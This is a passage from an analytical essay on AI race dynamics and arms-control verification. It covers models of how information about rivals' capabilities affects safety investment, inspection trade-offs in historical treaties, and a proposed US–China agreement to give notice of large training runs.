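At η = 0.9, a gap of 0.3 gives a safety level of one third, so the chance of disaster is two in three. A gap of 0.9 gives full safety.

If full safety work delayed a developer by ten months, the American lead of four to eight months in released models would give a safety level between 0.44 and 0.89. If the delay were four months or less, the leader would have no reason to skip any of the work. We can therefore infer little about safety from a lead in months without an estimate of how much time a laggard could save by skipping safety work.

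To find the overall risk, average over all possible gaps. When two capabilities are uniform between 0 and μ, the gap between them has density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². The risk of disaster is

∫₀^η (1 − Δ/η) · 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = η/μ − η²/(3μ²).

With η = 0.9 and μ = 3, this is 27%.

### When each side knows only itself

With private information, a state can't react to the gap, so it sets its safety according to its own capability. Suppose each state's safety is a fixed share *a* of its capability. A state that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε will now beat rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − *a*) higher than its own. The chance that its rival is in that range is ε/((1 − *a*)μ). In that case the state gains η*s*, because it gets *s* for winning instead of (1 − η)*s* for losing to a rival much like itself. The cut also costs it ε whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability *x*/μ.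 The gain and the cost balance when

η*s*/(1 − *a*) = *x*.

Since *s* = *ax*, this gives *a* = 1/(1 + η). Each state's safety is therefore *x*/(1 + η), again up to a maximum of 1.

Strong states are now careful and weak ones reckless, so disasters happen when both states are weak and the slightly stronger one wins. The capability of the stronger state has density 2*x*/μ². If μ is at least 1 + η, the risk is

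∫₀^(1+η) (1 − *x*/(1 + η)) · 2*x*/μ² d*x* = (1 + η)²/(3μ²).

With η = 0.9 and μ = 3, this is about 13%, half the risk under public information. The table gives the risk for other values of μ. In the first two rows μ is below 1 + η, so the integral for private information stops at μ.

| Maximum capability μ | Public information | Private information | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 65% | 44% |
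| 1.44 | 49% | 49% | 20% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 13% | 0% |
| 6 | 14% | 3% | 0% |

When capabilities vary widely (when μ is large), a race is more dangerous if the states know the gap between them than if they don't. States that know the gap take the most risk in close races, which become rarer roughly in proportion to 1/μ. States that don't know it take the most risk when both are weak, and such races become rarer faster, in proportion to 1/μ². The level of enmity, η, also matters. With μ = 3, public information is riskier only if η is above about 0.15, so friendlier rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities.

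Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which states don't even know their own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own, because a state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help. No real government knows so little about its own programme, and the researchers treat this case as a lower bound on what states know.

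### Why the answer changes when luck matters more

With public information the most dangerous race is a dead heat, and lower decisiveness quickly makes a dead heat safer. Suppose the two states have equal capability and equal safety. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. That is worth η*s* · *m*ε/4, while the cut costs ε/2, because the state wins half the time. These balance at

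*s* = 2/(η*m*), up to a maximum of 1.

At η = 0.9, two evenly matched states choose a safety level of 0.11 if *m* is 20, 0.37 if *m* is 6 and 0.74 if *m* is 3. They choose full safety if *m* is below about 2.2.

When information is private, states' behavior changes more slowly as *m* falls. The average gap between winner and loser is larger than in a dead heat, so a modest fall in *m* hardly changes who wins, and weak states have little reason to become more careful. In the main example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

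Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that public information is more dangerous between bitter rivals. The newer model suggests this result depends on their assumption that the better performer always wins.

The race becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it invests less in safety. In the no-information case with η = 0.9, safety falls by 45% if the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's (unless safety was at its maximum). This version seems closer to an AI race, since a country that comes second will still use what it has built.

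### Do real races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical races. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, both sides knew that the space race was close, and the United States hurried. Its first satellite launch failed that December, and it succeeded the following January. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

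They use the missile gap as an example of private information making a state reckless, and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But most of that build-up came after satellites had shown how few there were. American officials had also started with a false estimate, whereas states in the model are never wrong about the range of possible rivals.

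The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose sharply, and the project tested a bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

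Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. His regret fits the model, but the government's behaviour fits it less well, because the project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

### Seeing a rival stop

A state may want to know whether a rival has stopped development, as well as how capable it is. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what would make such a pause possible. They model two companies but note that the model may also apply to countries.

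Each of two companies advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. The leader's progress risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the profit from continuing, because whoever stops first knows that the other will see it and want to stop.

Racing forever can become self-sustaining if news of a stop arrives late, because a company that stops alone falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster. In one example, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average, say a year. If both companies are sure that the other is rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay in detecting a stop exceeds 15 years, so even slow monitoring is good enough to rule it out.

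Trust changes the result a great deal. Suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. There are two ways they could still avoid a disaster:

- **Stopping together on an agreed date.** Each is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop. Slow detection makes this expensive, because a company may have to race for a long time before it gets the news. Fast detection makes waiting cheap, so both wait and neither stops.
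- **One company stopping first.** It gambles that its rival will notice and follow. Fast detection makes the gamble more attractive.

In the example, stopping together works only if the average delay is longer than about 28 months, and stopping first works only if it is shorter than about seven months. Between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Using better monitoring to cut the delay from three years to one would therefore make things worse, but cutting it further to six months would make them better again.

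This result holds only for a narrow range of trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, their formulas imply that faster detection does this damage only if each side puts the chance that the other is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, as detection gets faster, companies can rely on stopping first before the point where stopping together fails. Below about 5%, even instant detection doesn't help. The result is a good reason to build trust alongside monitoring, rather than to avoid monitoring.

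### Models that nobody outside has seen

A company can also break a promise to slow down by improving models it hasn't released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each advance at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* that is slower than full speed. In the model, there is no danger as long as the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. "Pacing" means both companies advance at rate *g*.

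Each company's new models become visible only after a lag *L*. A company that cheats can race at full speed until its rival reacts, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If safety research moves at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5) and the lag is six months, the cheat gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

The companies can tolerate more lag when the danger is greater. If the risk is low, no pacing agreement survives, however short the lag, while at a high enough risk an agreement survives any lag because neither company wants to race. Between these extremes, an agreement survives only up to a certain lag. With the growth, discount and safety rates from one of the paper's examples and a constant rate of disaster, raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. Companies that underestimate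 the danger will therefore find it harder to keep an agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as METR, can shorten the lag. Such evaluators could help a lot, but only if rivals learn what they find. Redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic would limit what rivals learn.

Spies discourage a rival country from cheating only if the rival expects to be caught. A secret agent inside a Chinese laboratory could tell Washington that the laboratory was cheating, but the laboratory would have cheated believing that nobody was watching. To discourage cheating, a government may therefore have to reveal some of what it can see.

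### An experiment on falling behind

Experiments can test how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

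A winner who had always played unsafely had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafely half the time faced half that risk. Players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

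The results about rivals come from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to play unsafely if their opponent had just done so, and in the simpler versions of the analysis this more than doubled the odds. In the planned statistical model, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safely, each extra step ahead went with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out each player's first move, this effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play, if anything.

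The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness than to the idea that they panic when they fall behind. It can't show whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer, because every player had that information. The obvious next step is to add a comparison group of players who can't see their opponent's position.

### Knowledge that invites an attack

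So far, we have assumed that a state that falls behind can only cut corners on safety or accept defeat. A real state could also try to sabotage its rival's project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that rushes to build it might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. If the country keeps control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and the paper argues that they could do so fairly easily, by secretly degrading a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre.

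Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no leading power would dare try for dominance in AI, because each knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and say it already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend communicating clearly how a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from cities and making data centres more transparent. They also point out that governments have considered preventive attacks before, as when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

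Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, started from similar premises a few months earlier but reached a more worrying conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might risk a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to contain the war that followed. A country could race without a serious risk of such a war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves.

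The two papers agree that states would have an incentive to attack, but differ on whether that incentive would prevent a race or start a war. I expect deterrence to be less reliable here than with nuclear weapons, mainly because states would have to act on less certain information. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack it can hardly miss, whereas a state that wants to stop a superintelligence project has to estimate the project's progress and act before it succeeds. American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years, and an error of that size could lead a state to act far too late or attack a harmless data centre. The attack might also fail to remove the capability, since the owner could keep copies of a trained model elsewhere.

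Better intelligence would reduce those mistakes, but it could also make an attack more tempting. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state gets imperfect information about a weaker one's weapons programme. In the model, the strong state's estimate of when the programme will finish predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. A report that a rival is six months from a breakthrough could therefore be more dangerous than a report that it is pursuing one.

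The possibility of sabotage also undermines the race model's most reassuring result, that a large and well-known gap is safe. Such a gap stops the laggard from racing but gives it a reason to attack. With an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that accepts defeat by a fully safe leader gets a payoff of 0.1. If it can attack and expects a payoff above 0.1 after counting the risk of retaliation, it will prefer to do so.

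Katzke and Futerman think rivals can escape this problem because they see the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too, and races only out of fear that the other will. If they are right, the most useful thing to know about a rival is whether it is holding back. But if a government would rather win than see both sides stop, it would treat proof of its rival's restraint only as a chance to get ahead.

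### Where real states differ from the models

Military AI consists of many capabilities that arrive at different times, unlike the single prize that one state wins in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A country can be ahead in hacking and behind in drones, and if it loses in one area, it can still compete in the others. This lowers the stakes of each contest, which should make cutting corners less attractive.

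Governments also don't set the level of safety directly, because companies do most of the work on frontier AI and have their own reasons to hurry. Some safety work, such as making a system follow instructions, doesn't really slow a military down, because commanders can't rely on a system without it. Some disasters also hurt one side more than the other. A faulty targeting system mostly endangers its owner's troops and the people near them, so the owner has a stronger reason to be careful than the model allows.

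How information works in the models is the hardest part to match with real intelligence. In the models, information is public when both sides know both capabilities exactly and each knows that the other knows. An intelligence service usually gives its government a rough estimate that the rival doesn't know about. Such an estimate is neither public nor private information in the models' sense, so the results above don't directly show whether a state should spy more. They are more relevant to choices that inform both sides, such as publishing test results or showing a rival a new system.

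Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that both states know how decisive the race is. In practice a government has to guess, and it will cut corners on safety if it believes a small lead wins everything, even if it is wrong. Exaggerated claims about AI can therefore make a race more dangerous on their own.

How decisive a lead in AI is probably varies a lot between military uses. Where slow adoption reduces the advantage of a short lead, rivals should mostly be safer knowing where they stand. In hacking, and perhaps in AI research that speeds itself up, two close rivals might be safer if neither knew how close they were. It is probably too late to keep rivals from knowing this about released models, but not about unreleased ones.

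## Why states resist inspection

Two rivals may both want to limit a weapon, but each then has to check that the other complies, and governments have usually refused the necessary inspections. As a result, arms control is rare and states spend heavily on arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states don't avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to the outcome it would produce.

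The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think states resist inspection because inspectors learn too much. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Access that proves compliance may therefore also reveal secrets a rival can exploit, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look wherever it likes.

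### When a state can watch from outside

In one model, state A worries that state B will arm. The two are dividing something worth 1 in each period, such as a disputed territory. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, which could represent an attack or an arms race. B can secretly try to arm. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share as long as it doesn't catch B trying to arm.

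If B admits no inspectors, a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*].

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of a payoff next period, relative to the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| *S* | What the two sides together save by having a deal | 2 |
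| *k* | What one attempt costs B | 0.1 |
| *W* | What B can expect from a conflict once it has armed | 11 |
| *V* | What B gets if the deal collapses before it has armed | 5 |

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward B risks losing, since A can afford to pay B at most *S* for keeping the deal. A stops paying if B succeeds, because everyone then sees it, or if B fails and A notices the attempt.

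With the example values, the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.47. The left side is 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ. A deal is therefore possible only if τ is at least 0.28/1.71, or about 0.16.

A has a one-in-six chance of detecting B's effort in each period, and B needs ten periods on average to succeed. If B kept trying, A would still have about a 60% chance of catching it before it had armed.

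The requirement rises quickly for a weapon that is faster to build or more powerful. If λ doubles to 0.2, τ must be at least 0.43, and if *W* − *V* doubles to 12 instead, τ must be at least 0.50. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and don't look like civilian ships. They also think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when a country is allowed a hundred.

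### How inspection can break a deal

If A's satellites and spies can't detect enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that this would always make a deal possible if inspectors learned nothing of military use beyond whether B was arming. This is true even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, because without a deal A would face the same danger and would also have to pay for the arms race.

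B may refuse inspections if what the inspectors learn would help A in a conflict. In the example, the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20. Suppose a conflict now would be worth 13 to A and 5 to B, destroying the other 2. B can always expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth about 5.5 to it, so any deal it accepts leaves A with at most about 14.5. If inspections raise A's value of attacking from 13 to 15, A will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. B foresees this, so it keeps the inspectors out even if it does not intend to arm.

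An inspection deal must give the inspecting state enough access to deter its rival from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state is tempted to attack. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements. This is most likely where the banned weapon is small or looks civilian, so inspectors must search closely, and where other secrets are kept at the same sites. A country with a free press and civilian-owned factories has less to lose from inspection than one where the army runs the factories and the government hides the state of the economy.

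### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council told Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and made lifting sanctions conditional on this. The Arms Control Association explains that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept UN inspectors out of some sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

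Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research into captured Iraqi records, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors mainly to protect himself. Nearly all the visits he obstructed were to places connected with his security. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

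The United States could not have relied on monitoring Iraq from outside. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the war, and inspectors discovered it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying. The UN team was meant to be neutral, but Iraq had good reason to doubt this.

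The case doesn't fit the model perfectly, because in the model A knows how much B has to fear from inspection, and most American officials didn't understand Saddam's fears. Some intelligence analysts suggested he was worried about the regime's security, and if their superiors had believed them, his refusals would have been weaker evidence of hidden weapons. Saddam and his advisers also came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, which gave them another reason to stop cooperating.

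### Battleships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The great powers limited their large warships between the world wars but never agreed on limits for their armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspectors were unnecessary for counting ships or measuring guns. A country could have hidden a small excess in tonnage, but that would have made little difference.

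Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Inspection could have addressed both risks. Allied officials had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and the British and the French thought this had worked.

Britain would not accept the same treatment. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers were particularly worried about France, because French inspectors would have found out that Britain could hardly keep its promise to defend France against a German attack. In the model, the danger is that inspection helps a rival fight, but Britain also feared losing the confidence of a friend. The United States worried, as in the model, that a rival would learn too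 much, in this case Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman consider another explanation, that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and allow defensive ones. They find little support for it in the conference records, where each country tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

### The Cold War

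American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA estimate said that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. The Soviets described the same trade-off in a 1959 proposal to the UN. Coe and Vaynman find that the two countries made relatively few agreements, most of which covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's consent.

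In the failed 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers, the United States proposed inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own missile factories either. By the time the two countries signed the SALT I agreement in 1972, they could rely on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and interception that a state uses to monitor another without its cooperation. The United States could count Soviet launchers by satellite but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

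Satellites couldn't reliably count intermediate-range missiles because their mobile launchers could move at night, so in the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". It later realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth and radar technology, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

Engineers helped to make inspection acceptable by limiting what it revealed. One Soviet factory produced the SS-25 missile, which the proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty would allow, and could also make the SS-20, which it would ban. The two missiles had the same first stage. Coe and Vaynman describe an American X-ray device at the factory gate that measured the second stage. This distinguished the missiles without revealing how the permitted one worked. Under the treaty, signed in 1987, each side accepted inspectors at agreed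 sites and kept them out of its most sensitive ones.

Soviet leaders had also come to see inspection as less dangerous. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that the army was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would barely affect the balance of power.

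The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off clearly mattered in some very expensive cases. It is harder to say how often it was decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and judge the danger of inspection largely from what officials said about it. An official who disliked an agreement for other reasons could still have cited the risk of spying.

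### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and their most visible disagreement was a gap of four in the number of inspections allowed each year. Seismometer readings couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Pierce Corden recounts that a conference of experts outlined a monitoring network in 1958, but later research showed the task was harder than they had expected. In 1959, scientists described how a country could muffle a secret test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The United States therefore insisted on inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory.

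The bargaining began with a misunderstanding. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had said two to four inspections a year might be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten, already a concession from the earlier range of twelve to twenty. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspection unnecessary and was offering two or three only to get an agreement.

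By April 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the West was demanding seven. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), also describes a deadlock over procedure. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number before settling other matters, while the West wanted to decide first how the inspectors would work. Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, put the proposed quota at 30, or slightly more than four a year, though the State Department said no specific number had been discussed.

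The Soviet Union objected to inspections mainly because it feared spying. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, and he admitted that a suspicious tremor might happen near a secret base. A top-secret American paper from 1963, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, concluded that the Soviets mainly feared inspectors would find targets for an attack on their nuclear forces. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the Soviets held that verification without disarmament amounted to espionage.

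On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the National Security Archive (2003). The treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind for which the West wanted inspectors.

A rough calculation helps show what four extra inspections were worth. Suppose instruments left 30 tremors a year unexplained, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 43% chance of catching at least one test with three inspections and a 76% chance with seven. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 10% and 23%. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but even with exact figures, neither government could have calculated whether three inspections were enough.

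### Who decides what is adequate

Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the figures of three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. He draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who argues that technical evidence alone can't settle whether verification is "adequate". Scientists can estimate how small an explosion an instrument will detect and how much it would cost to hide a larger one. Politicians then have to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

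The argument over whether countries could hide nuclear tests in underground cavities is typical. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the geology would be favourable and the construction would go well, and treated any chance of successful cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard such a test would be to carry out and what would happen to a country that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but those claims could not determine how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

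The American standard for effective verification also changed. In 1988 the diplomat Paul Nitze told the Senate that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. In 1991 the secretary of state, James Baker, added that verification should also detect marginal violations that posed no immediate risk to American security.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that governments agree on verification when the most important people at home and abroad want an agreement and believe its drawbacks are tolerable. Opponents of arms control can block it by worsening disagreements over verification. Gallagher's later book, *The Politics of Verification*, adds that the assumptions behind American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made a lasting agreement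 harder to reach.

Many scholars have seen domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. *Politics of verification* describes how American supporters and opponents of arms control both exaggerated during the Cold War. Supporters claimed that satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents drew up long lists of Soviet violations. Nearly all the relevant facts were secret, so the public couldn't judge who was right.

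Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes are hard to settle only because inspection is dangerous. If inspections revealed nothing but compliance, doves could accept whatever level of inspection the most suspicious hawk demanded, and both countries could sign. This is a good answer to hawks who want proof, but not to those who wouldn't sign even with it. Gallagher's history ends with such a case, in which the Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. Coe and Vaynman themselves mention that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad.

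A comparison of signed treaties also suggests that politics matters. Uppsala University (2026) scored treaties by how intensively they provide for verification. Those dealing with high risks scored about 14 points more on average than those dealing with low risks, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only about 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored about 36. The researchers think politics explains these exceptions better than the level of risk does. However, the comparison provides little evidence about the talks that failed, which are the cases Coe and Vaynman most want to explain.

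The two explanations are compatible. Politicians decide how much proof to demand, and the more they demand, the more the other side has to reveal. Politics worked in the opposite direction in the Soviet decision of 1986, when the leaders overruled the officers who had exaggerated the danger.

### Missile silos, biological agents and AI

Inspection is more dangerous for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes much of the difference to two features. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is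 low, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

| Technology | Military use easy to distinguish? | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos, from about 1970 | Yes | Low | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships | Yes | High | Limits without inspections |
| Nuclear material | No | Low | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
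| Biological agents, since the 1950s | No | High | A ban with no inspection system |
| AI | No | High, and rising | Vaynman and Volpe expect no workable controls |

They classified 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. Five cases were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone". The only arms control agreement in that group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

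Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets during the 1960s. At first the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. Later it put missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make SALT I possible, whereas Vaynman and Coe had earlier credited better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so their effects are difficult to separate.

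In the 1970s, civilian spacecraft became able to approach and dock with other objects in orbit, so a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle wasn't a weapon but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets check. By then both countries' armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites, and the Reagan administration warned in a 1984 report that inspecting satellites could reveal too much about them.

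Biological agents present the same problem. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, as Daley points out, and the equipment around it may contain valuable trade secrets. To protect such secrets, the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The US government also wanted to protect its biodefence programme.

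Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult. An inspector might need to examine a system's inner workings to learn whether it was military, and those workings could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts check against objective standards. Researchers studying the inner workings of AI models don't yet have methods that all experts would accept.

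This is a prediction, because the 24 technologies did not include AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which would probably have excluded most military AI. Their argument is also mainly about software. Daley places the computing power used to train advanced models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Satellites can already spot a large data centre, but inspectors who checked how it was used might also learn about its work for an intelligence agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, cites one researcher who thinks verification could become manageable if it focused on chips, and another who wants to make military and civilian AI systems easier to distinguish.

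Daley warns that AI could also make inspection more dangerous. Even limited records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or where its computing capacity is weakest, especially if a rival's AI combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the records and study them later with a better system. A government that feared this would release less information. Opponents of an agreement could then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access, which would make the government even more fearful.

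Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to agree on how they use AI than on which systems they are allowed to possess. An agreement on use requires much less access, but a state might discover a violation only after the damage was done, so the agreement would give it little protection against strategic surprise.

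## What could be verified about AI between rivals

The least that two rivals could promise each other about AI is to give warning before starting a large training run, with no limit on how capable their models become. Daley uses such an agreement between the United States and China as a test case. It would require much less than a cap on capability, but he thinks it could still reduce the harm from a surprise.

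### An agreement to give warning

The agreement would work roughly as follows:

1. Both governments pass laws that oblige AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters to declare any training run above an agreed amount of computation before it starts. An undeclared run of that size is a violation.
2. The operators keep records of chip use that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
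3. A technical secretariat, which the two governments run jointly, receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with inventories of each side's chips and with other monitoring.
4. If the figures don't add up, the secretariat asks for "managed access", a visit during which the host may shield unrelated secrets.
5. A serious breach has consequences that the governments agreed on beforehand, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

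Daley thinks both states would want this only if they expect AI development to continue, neither expects a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A state that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to give notice. Other countries also host chips and cloud services, so a real agreement would need their help.

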